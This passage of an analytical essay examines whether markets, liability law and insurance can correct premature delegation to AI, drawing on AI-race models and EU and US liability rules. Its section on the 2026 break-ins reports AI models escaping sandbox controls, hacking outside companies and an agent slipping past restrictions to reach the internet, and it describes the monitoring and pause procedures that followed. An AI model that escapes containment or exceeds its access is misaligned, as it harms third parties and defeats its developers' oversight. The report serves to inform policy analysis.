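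In an invented example, a senior researcher can review an agent's work for $200 and will catch any error. An error that gets through costs the laboratory $1,000 and other people $4,000. When the agent succeeds 46% of the time, a review saves the laboratory $540 on average, more than the review costs. Once the success rate passes 80%, a review saves the laboratory less than $200, so it stops reviewing. But if everyone's losses count, reviews are worthwhile until the agent succeeds 96% of the time. A laboratory whose models keep improving therefore has to pass through a range, from 80% to 96%, in which it skips reviews that would be worthwhile overall.

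Krueger also expects that as AI gets faster, laboratories will give up far more research for each week they spend on human review. An organization may take weeks to discuss a result and decide what to do next, while an AI system that feeds its results straight into the next experiment may need only milliseconds.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They had broken into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

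Other developers besides OpenAI have reported similar incidents. Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three companies, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Meta disclosed that its models had gained access to real organizations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

The organizations that the models broke into had not chosen to take part in these tests. They presumably bore the first costs, such as staff time to investigate and secure their systems. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether they can make the developers pay.

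OpenAI also bore losses, mostly from its own response to the incident. It lost research time, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for development. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass this cost on to customers directly. The monitoring helps protect outsiders from future incidents but does not compensate anyone already harmed.

These incidents were far from catastrophic, and they were easy cases in one respect, because the victims were organizations that could investigate a break-in and complain publicly. If a delegated experiment introduced a subtle flaw into a model, and later models inherited the flaw, there might be no victim to raise the alarm until much later.

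### Why did OpenAI pause?

After the July discovery, OpenAI shut down part of the system it uses to train models and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also did no reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show that the alert is false within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run.

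On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on October 1 with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

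OpenAI also changed its procedures. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Under the rules in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

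OpenAI corrected itself more forcefully than Knight Capital, which made small fixes after a warning incident in 2011. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work for 11 days over an incident that seems to have done little damage. But the September escape came only two months after the July discovery, from systems that OpenAI had just strengthened.

Competition is an unlikely reason for the pause, because pausing gave rivals time to catch up. Pressure from customers is slightly more likely. The July break-ins hurt outsiders, but a business that runs OpenAI's agents on its own computers has good reason to ask whether those agents stay where they should. However, there is no sign that customers left or threatened to leave.

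OpenAI's own exposure probably mattered more. Its models had broken into the infrastructure that holds its research, so part of the harm in July fell on OpenAI itself. Conscience may also have mattered. Two weeks before the September pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers of fast AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

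OpenAI also did not attribute the pause to a government order. But it was asking governments for rules at the time, and a company that expects regulation has a reason to show that it can restrain itself. Outsiders can't separate these motives. The pause is good evidence that a developer can correct itself, but it is weak evidence for market self-correction because lost customers, a falling share price and the threat of failure played no visible part.

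The restrictions may also have slowed AI research less than they seem to have. On August 7, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI limited it to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used on other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total dropped by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that developers will shift computing power to other uses when new controls restrict one model.

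That may be a good outcome if the other models are safer, but it means that pausing one model doesn't stop the race. OpenAI did not abandon Astra either. In September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and described the stronger safeguards needed for release.

### Wouldn't a catastrophe hurt the developers too?

An important objection to treating this as a problem of externalized harm is that developers are exposed to the harm too. They could not escape human extinction the way a factory owner can avoid the factory's pollution by living upstream. If developers were rational and knew the risks, they would already have a strong reason to be careful. On this view, the problem is ignorance, because the effects of widespread AI use over decades are hard to predict. The remedy would be more research into the risks rather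 than, for example, a tax on AI development.

Developers do share the danger, as the objection says, but each bears only a tiny part of the expected harm. Krueger imagines a person who can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, that person's own expected loss is $10, while the total for the world's roughly eight billion people is $80 billion. In the delegation condition, the developer's share of the harm, s, is therefore about one eight-billionth.

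This reply works best when the risk is small. Few people would accept a 10% chance of their own death for any sum of money. A founder who believed the risk was that high would have a strong selfish reason to stop.

But developers may judge a high risk to be low. OpenAI's September safety case contained a false assumption about internet access, which was fairly simple to check compared with the aims of a future AI system that does research. Competition makes such misjudgments more dangerous because the most optimistic laboratory determines whether a risky step is taken. Suppose five laboratories are each considering a step that is in fact too risky, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. With two laboratories, the chance is 36%. Real laboratories use similar methods and read each other's research,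 so they probably make many of the same mistakes, which would lower both figures.

Ignorance therefore explains part of the problem, and better research would help. But it doesn't explain why a developer who thinks the risk is high might carry on. Most economists who model AI races start their explanation from the developer's belief that a rival will go ahead anyway.

### When a rival would go ahead anyway

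*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. In this race, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally, whoever causes it.

In a simplified example, two laboratories compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it wins a prize worth $50 billion, and the other gets nothing. Whichever laboratory goes first, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, in which case there is no prize. Going first therefore has an expected value of $45 billion before counting the harm. The table shows each laboratory's expected result in billions of dollars.

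| Cost of a catastrophe to each laboratory | It goes first | Its rival goes first | Nobody goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | +35 | –10 | 0 |
| $1,000 billion | –55 | –100 | 0 |
| $10,000 billion | –955 | –1,000 | 0 |

However bad the catastrophe, deploying first is $45 billion better for a laboratory than letting its rival deploy first, because the harm appears in both columns and cancels out. In the second and third rows, a laboratory that expects its rival to deploy will race to deploy first, even though it expects a loss. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

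Tan also argues that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", won't stop the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. In 2026 OpenAI paused and then resumed, which fits this argument so far, but pauses of a few weeks can't show whether the argument is right. One remedy in the model is to share the prize. If the winner in the example had to give half of it to the loser, neither laboratory would gain by going first.

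The result depends on the assumption that the rival won't wait. In the second and third rows, each laboratory does best if neither goes, so neither has a reason to go if each trusts the other to wait. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Their model covers players who can still choose whether to race, while Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the opponent is speeding up.

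The cancellation also requires that a second laboratory adds no risk of its own. That is plausible if everything depends on the first AGI, but less so for delegated research, where each laboratory's agents could cause a separate disaster. If two laboratories each independently create a 10% risk of catastrophe, the combined risk is 19%, and either one can lower it by 9 percentage points by holding back. If a catastrophe would cost that laboratory $1,000 billion, holding back reduces its expected harm by $90 billion, which is more than the whole prize, so it would hold back out of self-preservation even if its rival went ahead.

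So the shared-catastrophe objection fails in a race like Tan's and partly succeeds in one where the risks add up. It is uncertain which kind of race is more realistic. A developer who expects a single decisive breakthrough will find Tan's more convincing, and developers who talk about AGI as a finish line encourage each other to think that way.

### Do more competitors mean less safety?

In an early statement of the problem from inside OpenAI, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that companies may all prefer to develop AI carefully and yet fail to do so, because each fears losing ground to the others. They thought this was avoidable, and that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when all gain a lot from caution, and when all lose heavily if nobody is careful. Cooperation is also more likely when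 a company loses little by being cautious alone and gains little by being careless while others are careful.

Askell and colleagues disagree on the last of these conditions with Tan, who holds that a larger shared loss makes the race worse. They think companies can still choose to cooperate, so a frightening outcome gives companies a reason to do so.

They also stressed that going first may not be an advantage. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and will know more about the market and the law. Their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios in which the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. They thought AI development might be a race to stay ahead rather than to reach a finish line. In such a race, as in the all-pay auction described earlier, both the number of competitors and the gap between them matter.

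*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety when being first to AGI is enormously valuable. In the model, when more firms compete, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and disaster becomes more likely. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

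In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors face less pressure and slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. OpenAI's pauses were not commitments of this kind, because everyone knew that it meant to resume. Binding rules could have the same effect as a commitment, and Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support regulation for that reason as well as out of public spirit. Pachocki's call for mandatory rules could therefore reflect conscience, self-interest or both.

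In the model, when there are only a few firms, giving them more resources can improve safety, because they can devote more to it without falling behind. Restricting their computing power could reduce safety, so the model does not support every way of slowing AI down. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci reach a more mixed conclusion, using a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm can deploy its AI in the first period, when it may still be unsafe, or spend that period testing and decide later whether to deploy. A firm that deploys early wins a larger share of the market. If its system turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system.

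Both firms may then deploy early in a race to the bottom, even though they would earn more in total if both waited. Sometimes each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out. The race is more likely when the two systems carry similar risks, because similar systems are more likely to be safe together, and being first matters most when both are safe. If only one is safe, its owner will get the market anyway once the other has to withdraw.

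But a firm may also wait too long. If the systems are similar and testing is unreliable, each firm would rather let the other deploy first and bear the harm from any dangers it discovers. In the model, the firms race to the bottom when the technology is least likely to be unsafe. As that likelihood rises, they first become too cautious, and then the risk becomes high enough to stop both from deploying early.

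In Choi and colleagues' model, a greater risk eventually stops the race, whereas in Tan's, a worse catastrophe never does. The main reason is that a firm that waits in Choi and colleagues' model avoids paying for the harm its rival causes, while in Tan's it suffers that harm anyway. Choi and colleagues also assume that firms can withdraw a dangerous system before it does more damage. That assumption fits the break-ins of 2026 reasonably well, but not an AI system that people can no longer switch off.

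The models therefore differ less in how they treat competition than in what they assume the laboratories are competing over. Adding competitors looks dangerous if one breakthrough decides everything, but it may do little harm if mistakes are reversible and latecomers can learn from them. In that case, the first to deploy may even give the others useful information. The models of Tan and of Choi and colleagues have only two players, so they don't show the effect of adding more.

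Reducing the number of laboratories would create its own problems. Krueger worries about extreme concentration of power if a highly capable AI system serves only its developer. A laboratory with no rivals could also still delegate too early. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's interest in when to deploy matches society's only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. To meet that condition, a laboratory that kept a third of the benefits would have to bear a third of the harm from a global catastrophe, which is more than any company could pay.

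## Can liability and insurance put the harm back on the delegator?

Liability law helps decide who pays for the harm caused by AI errors. Most of these errors are small enough for somebody to pay for, although no company could pay for a third of a global catastrophe. A rule that makes delegators compensate their victims raises s, the delegator's share of the harm, without requiring an official to approve or forbid each delegation.

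How far s rises depends on how many victims claim, how many of them win, and how much of their loss the court awards. In the first example, each of the bank's errors costs the bank $1,000 and other people $5,000. Suppose the law entitles those people to full compensation, but only one in five claims and half of those win. The bank then expects to pay another $500 per error, which raises s from 17% to 25%. With 100 errors a year, it loses $150,000, so it keeps a system that saves it $400,000. It would drop the system only if victims recovered more than 60% of their losses on average.

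### Negligence and strict liability

Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, can stop a delegation that a negligence rule would allow. Suppose a delivery company can save $1 million a year by letting an AI system fly its drones without pilots. Crashes would do $3 million of damage a year to people on the ground, or $1.5 million if the company spent $200,000 a year on extra testing. Under a negligence rule that requires the testing, the company tests, owes nothing for the remaining crashes, and gains $800,000 a year, while people on the ground lose $1.5 million. Under strict liability, the company would also have to pay that $1.5 million and would lose $700,000 a year by delegating, so it keeps its pilots.

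The difference arises because courts in negligence cases mostly examine how carefully a firm does something (what Trout calls its care level) and seldom whether it should do it at all (its activity level). Premature delegation is often a problem of activity level. A court could decide that flying without pilots was itself negligent, but it would then have to weigh the benefits of the whole practice against its risks, which is hard for a judge to do in a case about one broken roof.

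Strict liability can also deter worthwhile delegation. Keeping the pilots would be the wrong choice if customers gained more than $700,000 a year from pilotless deliveries.

### What stops victims from collecting

Under either rule, a victim has to show who caused the harm. The developer can blame the deployer's setup, and the deployer can blame the model. The job applicants suing Workday have spent more than three years on such questions.

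When each victim's loss is too small to sue over, a class action can help if the claims are similar enough to try together. Class actions do little about market-wide harm, such as a flash crash, where there may be no single firm to sue. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to compensate outsiders for purely financial losses, so the bakery's employees and the café next door would probably get nothing even if they could trace their losses to the bank.

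Contracts limit other claims. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer at roughly a year's fees. If the bank pays $50,000 a year for its credit model, the vendor would owe the bank at most $50,000, even if the model's errors do $600,000 of damage. Consumers often accept similar terms when they click to use a service. A contract can't bind outsiders who never signed it, but they still face the other obstacles. A victim who overcomes all of them still can't collect more than the firm has.

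### Can a company blame its AI?

Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that deny responsibility for what their AI systems do. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers could claim the discount after they had traveled. Air Canada refused to pay, and suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

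The ruling does not bind other courts, and such awards can cover only a small part of the harm. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers in the same way and only Moffatt had claimed, Air Canada would have paid about 0.1% of their losses.

California has since written the principle into law. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers delegators as well as the companies that build the models. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the statute took effect on January 1, 2026. It does not impose strict liability, since defendants can still dispute causation or argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. A company whose agent does something nobody expected will probably make the second argument.

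A German case involved harm to outsiders rather than customers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked Munich publishers to subscription scams. On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court granted an interim injunction against Google (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court refused Google the protection that earlier German rulings had given search engines for listing other people's pages. The court said an AI Overview makes "independent, new, and substantive statements", so Google is directly responsible for them (quoted in Canadian Lawyer, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

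The publishers had an advantage over most outsiders because the false statements named them and were publicly visible. An injunction stops further harm but doesn't compensate for past harm, so Google's cost is mainly correcting its summaries. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

### What Europe's new product rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which revises the EU's rules on defective products, treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect harmed them, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until December 9,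 2026, to bring their own laws into line.

Several of its provisions address the obstacles above. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the company must hand over relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between defect and damage, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them. No contract can limit what they owe the victim. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its software updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

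The directive is much narrower in the harms it covers. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Someone run over by a defective robotaxi can claim. The bakery can't recover its lost sales, PocketOS could not have claimed for its business database, and a job applicant rejected by biased software can't claim for lost pay. Other national laws may help them, but the most generous rules on proof don't apply to claims under those laws.

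Companies also keep a defense under which they owe nothing if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while they controlled the product. This could matter a lot for AI, because a developer could argue that nobody yet knows how to find a hidden flaw in a large model. Member states may remove this defense for particular categories of product.

The directive places liability mainly on manufacturers and importers, which are often not the delegators. A company that develops an AI system for its own use counts as the manufacturer, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic system does not unless it substantially modifies the system. The manufacturer will pass some of its costs on in the price, but this makes the hospital more careful only if the price depends on how the hospital uses the system.

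A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more delegators. The European Commission published it in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against companies that use AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

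### Bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a general liability law for AI, and Axios considers suits under existing law one of the main near-term routes to redress. Those suits have had some success. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, for example, a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer go ahead, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes.

The most ambitious proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19, 2026, that mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models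 take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The break-ins of summer 2026 fit that description. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, and by then developers may have delegated much more to AI.

Other drafts would also expand liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The Senate draft is therefore closer to a general rule for delegators than the SAFE AI draft is.

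Some proposals would instead lower the developer's share of liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The reasoning behind such bargains, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains, is that a company that can't be sued has less to hide. Disclosure could help a hospital choose a safer product, but it does little for a third party, who doesn't choose the product and would lose the right to sue. The Fulcrum also describes a federal policy framework that opposes open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when others misuse their tools.

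### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

None of these rules makes a company pay for harm that would bankrupt it. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award them when an AI system has done limited harm in a way that could have ended in disaster, so that developers pay for catastrophic risk.

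Suppose a certain kind of failure causes 1,000 minor incidents, each costing $1 million, for every catastrophe costing $50 billion. A court would add $50 million to the damages in each minor case. The developer would then have paid for the catastrophe by the time one could be expected, while it still had the money to do so.

A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts might disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a rule Weil would change. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award here would be 50 times. The developer would also have a strong new reason to hide minor incidents or settle them quietly. And the scheme would collect nothing for a catastrophe that arrives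 without warning, which may be the kind that worries people most.

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could cover, the other leading developers would pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman models this on the funds through which American insurers cover the policyholders of a failed insurer. Victims would receive more, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others, share safety tools and agree on audits.

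The obvious objection is that a company may take more risks if its rivals will pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is that they would pay nothing until the responsible company had spent everything it had. Companies already leave losses beyond their assets to their victims, so the proposal moves those losses to rivals, who are in a better position to object. He concedes that the proposal depends on sound liability law, because if courts seldom find developers liable, rivals will seldom have losses to share.

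The proposal could also make a race worse. Suppose a catastrophe costs $500 billion, the responsible laboratory can pay $200 billion, and three equally risky rivals would split the other $300 billion. Today the laboratory that causes the catastrophe loses $200 billion and its rivals pay no damages. Under shared liability, a rival that held back would still pay $100 billion, so the financial advantage of not causing the catastrophe would fall by half. As in Tan's model, a laboratory has no reason to let someone else go first if it bears the loss either way. Shared liability would therefore help most if the laboratories used it to agree on limits for everyone.

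Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, models a third scheme on American nuclear power. It would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, even if no fault was proven, and would have to carry insurance. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would know the most they could lose. Trout expects developers will usually be better placed than users to prevent harm as systems become more autonomous.

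The insurance also addresses the problem of the most optimistic laboratory, which would have to pay a premium based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that companies can't pay unlimited damages anyway, so a cap set well above their assets still improves on the present. Trout also argues that raising it much beyond, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But if the problem is premature delegation, society may need them to do less. Making the developer solely liable would also mean that the hospital or bank that deployed the system too early wouldn't pay for the catastrophe. And $200 billion is ten times what commercial insurers could cover for one company, according to Trout's later article. Trout expects governments to insure the risks that private insurers can't, which would return part of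 the cost to taxpayers.

### A price for delegating

With insurance, a company pays today for a loss that may happen later. An insurer covering the payments company's whole loss might charge $22 million a year, the expected $20 million plus 10% for the insurer's own costs. Delegating saves the company only $10 million, so it would not delegate. If the company bought the $5 million of testing, the premium would fall to $4.4 million, and delegating would leave it $600,000 ahead.

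Insurance premiums would correct several of the failures described earlier. A manager who plans to leave in four years would see the premium in this year's budget. The 82 lucky companies that had no disaster in ten years would have paid premiums for all ten, so their delegations would no longer look costless.

This assumes that the insurer can tell a tested system from an untested one. Suppose it relies on a short questionnaire and charges every payments company $8 million. The company now delegates without testing and gains $2 million. Testing would cost it $5 million and save it nothing, although it would have tested if it were uninsured and liable for the full loss. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. Insurers often respond by making the customer bear the first part of any loss. Here the company would test only if it bore at least the first $313 million, which is more than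 a company with $300 million in assets could pay.

Insurance can make a firm more or less careful. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's monitoring, pricing and safety requirements outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Insurance adds little protection against small risks and harm to customers, which markets already help limit, and more against catastrophes that harm outsiders.

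For frontier AI, Trout concludes that insurance has large potential but that the market won't realize it unless lawmakers require the largest developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. The best insurer would be a single specialized one, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it covers. With no competitors, it could fund safety research and impose strict requirements without losing customers. Developers could not use a pure captive, an insurer that a firm sets up to cover only itself, because the risk would stay with the firm. A broad requirement to insure everyday AI risks would be a worse policy.

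Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the article, but a law requiring developers to buy insurance would benefit an AI insurer. The recommendation also relies heavily on the example of nuclear power, where reactors are few, inspectors can visit them, and designs change slowly. An AI developer may change its most capable model several times a year, and an insurer would have to hire people who could judge each version.

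### Lessons from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a less hopeful lesson from cybersecurity, where many people once expected insurers to make companies safer. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison to AI because it also involves constantly changing software and failures that companies prefer not to discuss.

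Liability may even have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who respond to such attacks for a 2022 study, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often take charge after a breach and discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a written report could help people suing the company. Insurers then lack the information they need to tell which precautions work. An AI laboratory that feared punitive damages for every near miss would have even more reason to put lawyers in charge of its investigations.

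Competition also weakens insurers' discipline. Trout reviews examples from critics of regulation by insurance, in which some insurers underpriced policies to win market share and others encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

After losses from ransomware rose sharply around 2020, cyber insurers raised prices and began to refuse customers without basic protections, such as a second login step. That counts in favor of insurance for harms that happen often. But insurers changed only after a wave of claims, and nobody wants to wait for a wave of AI catastrophes before insurers learn what to require. Trout answers that nuclear insurers also had few accidents to learn from, so they sent engineers to inspect plants and modeled how an accident might unfold. This worked because engineers understood how reactors fail, and nobody understands large AI models nearly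 as well.

Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI claims. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. WR Berkley's wording would have excluded claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

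An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that delegated, which encourages caution if the company can pay. If it can't, the people it harmed can't collect from an insurer either. The largest developers have also had trouble finding enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought that figure was too high. Even $300 million is only 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company.

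## Which high-value decisions fall on which side?

Insurers are still learning to price AI risks, and regulators and courts can't examine every delegation, so it helps to know which delegations the market can correct without them. Asking five questions in order gives a rough answer.

1. Does the delegator pay most of the loss? If it doesn't, it can profit from a delegation that does more harm than good.
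2. Can it afford to pay? Losses beyond its assets fall on someone else, whatever the law says.
3. Can anyone trace the loss to the AI system's decision? A firm that blames bad luck will keep the system.
4. Does the loss show before the firm delegates much more? An error that takes ten years to appear can affect ten years of decisions.
5. Can the firm recover and learn, or can its rivals learn from its failure?

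One "no" is enough to block market self-correction, so any remaining questions can be skipped. "Most" means more than half, but this is only a rule of thumb because the share needed rises with the gain from delegating.

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the market can correct an error but may not prevent it. Knight Capital bore the losses from its error and could trace it within the hour, yet Goldman Sachs made a similar mistake a year later. A firm may also delegate too early just to keep up with a rival.

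The table gives the first "no" for twelve kinds of decision. The entries are judgments about a typical large delegator.

| Decision and error | Who pays first | Who else pays | First "no" | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on own account: a bad position | Firm's owners | Its lenders, if it fails | None | Market |
| Trading on own account: adding to a crash | Other investors | Firms that need to raise money | Pays most | Regulator |
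| Acquisitions and capital allocation | Firm's owners | Staff, suppliers | Traceable | Market, slowly |
| Choice of research projects | Firm's owners | People who needed the missing product | Traceable | Market, slowly |
| Pricing: too low | Firm's owners | Competitors | None | Market |
| Pricing: high in step with rivals | Customers | People who can no longer afford to buy | Pays most | Regulator or court |
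| Lending: a bad loan | Lender | Borrower | None | Market |
| Lending: a wrongful refusal | Applicant | Applicant's staff and customers | Pays most | Regulator, sometimes a rival lender |
| Insurance: paying an invalid claim | Insurer | Other policyholders | None | Market |
| Insurance: denying a valid claim | Patient | Family, hospital | Pays most | Regulator or court |
| Hiring: an unsuitable employee | Employer | Colleagues | None | Market |
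| Hiring: rejecting a suitable applicant | Applicant | Applicant's family | Pays most | Court |
| Medical treatment: an injury | Patient | Family, health insurer | Pays most | Court or regulator |
| Releasing code: a failure in other firms' systems | Firms that use the code | Their customers | Pays most | Market if users can leave, or court |
| Public benefits: a false debt | Claimant | Taxpayers, later | Pays most | Court |
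| Military: a strike on civilians | Civilians | Their families and communities | Pays most | Usually none |
| AI research: a wasted experiment | Laboratory | Its investors | None | Market |
| AI research: an escape or a hidden flaw | Outsiders | Laboratory, possibly everyone | Pays most | Regulator |

Six of the twelve decisions appear twice, because one type of error falls mainly on the delegator and another falls mainly on other people.

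### When the owners pay but can't find the mistake

Trading on the firm's own account is the easiest case. The firm risks its own capital and sees the result quickly. It can even check the trades its system turned down. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) does this for a kind of cryptocurrency trading by tracking the market after a program declines a trade. The later price doesn't show exactly what the firm would have earned, since its own order might have moved the market, but it is far better evidence than most firms have about the options they rejected.

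Acquisitions are harder to classify. Microsoft finished buying Nokia's phone business in April 2014, and in July 2015 it wrote off $7.6 billion and announced up to 7,800 job cuts. Microsoft could easily afford the loss, and its shareholders bore most of it, but the job cuts also hurt thousands of employees. People made the decision to buy, but if an AI system had recommended it, Microsoft's managers would still have had to work out whether the recommendation was bad or they had mishandled a good purchase.

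Suppose the acquisitions an AI system chooses lose 10% of their price on average, with a typical deal ending up 50 percentage points above or below that average. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 200 deals, or fifty years at four deals a year, to be confident that the system was losing money.

Other capital allocation decisions show results sooner. A retailer that lets an AI system choose 200 store sites will know within a couple of years how they compare with the sites its staff chose. A decision falls on the side that markets correct if the firm makes it often and sees the results quickly. A decision to enter China or build one enormous factory meets neither condition. Impatient investors or a takeover bidder can still act on such decisions, but they judge the whole company, and the AI system may be a small part of what went wrong.

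Choosing research projects has the same problem, as the drug company with the slightly worse AI system showed. It may also fail the first question. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. If a drug company's AI system overlooks a good compound, the company loses profit, but patients may lose much more, and they will never know because nobody has made the drug.

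### The mistakes a lender never sees

Suppose a lender uses an AI system to decide on 1,000 loan applications. The system approves 20 people who default, costing the lender $10,000 each, and the $200,000 loss shows up in the lender's accounts. It also refuses 50 people who would have repaid. Each loses $5,000, perhaps because a plumber can't replace a van or a shop can't buy its Christmas stock. Their losses total $250,000, more than the lender's, but no one's accounts show that total.

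The vendor now offers a stricter version of the system.

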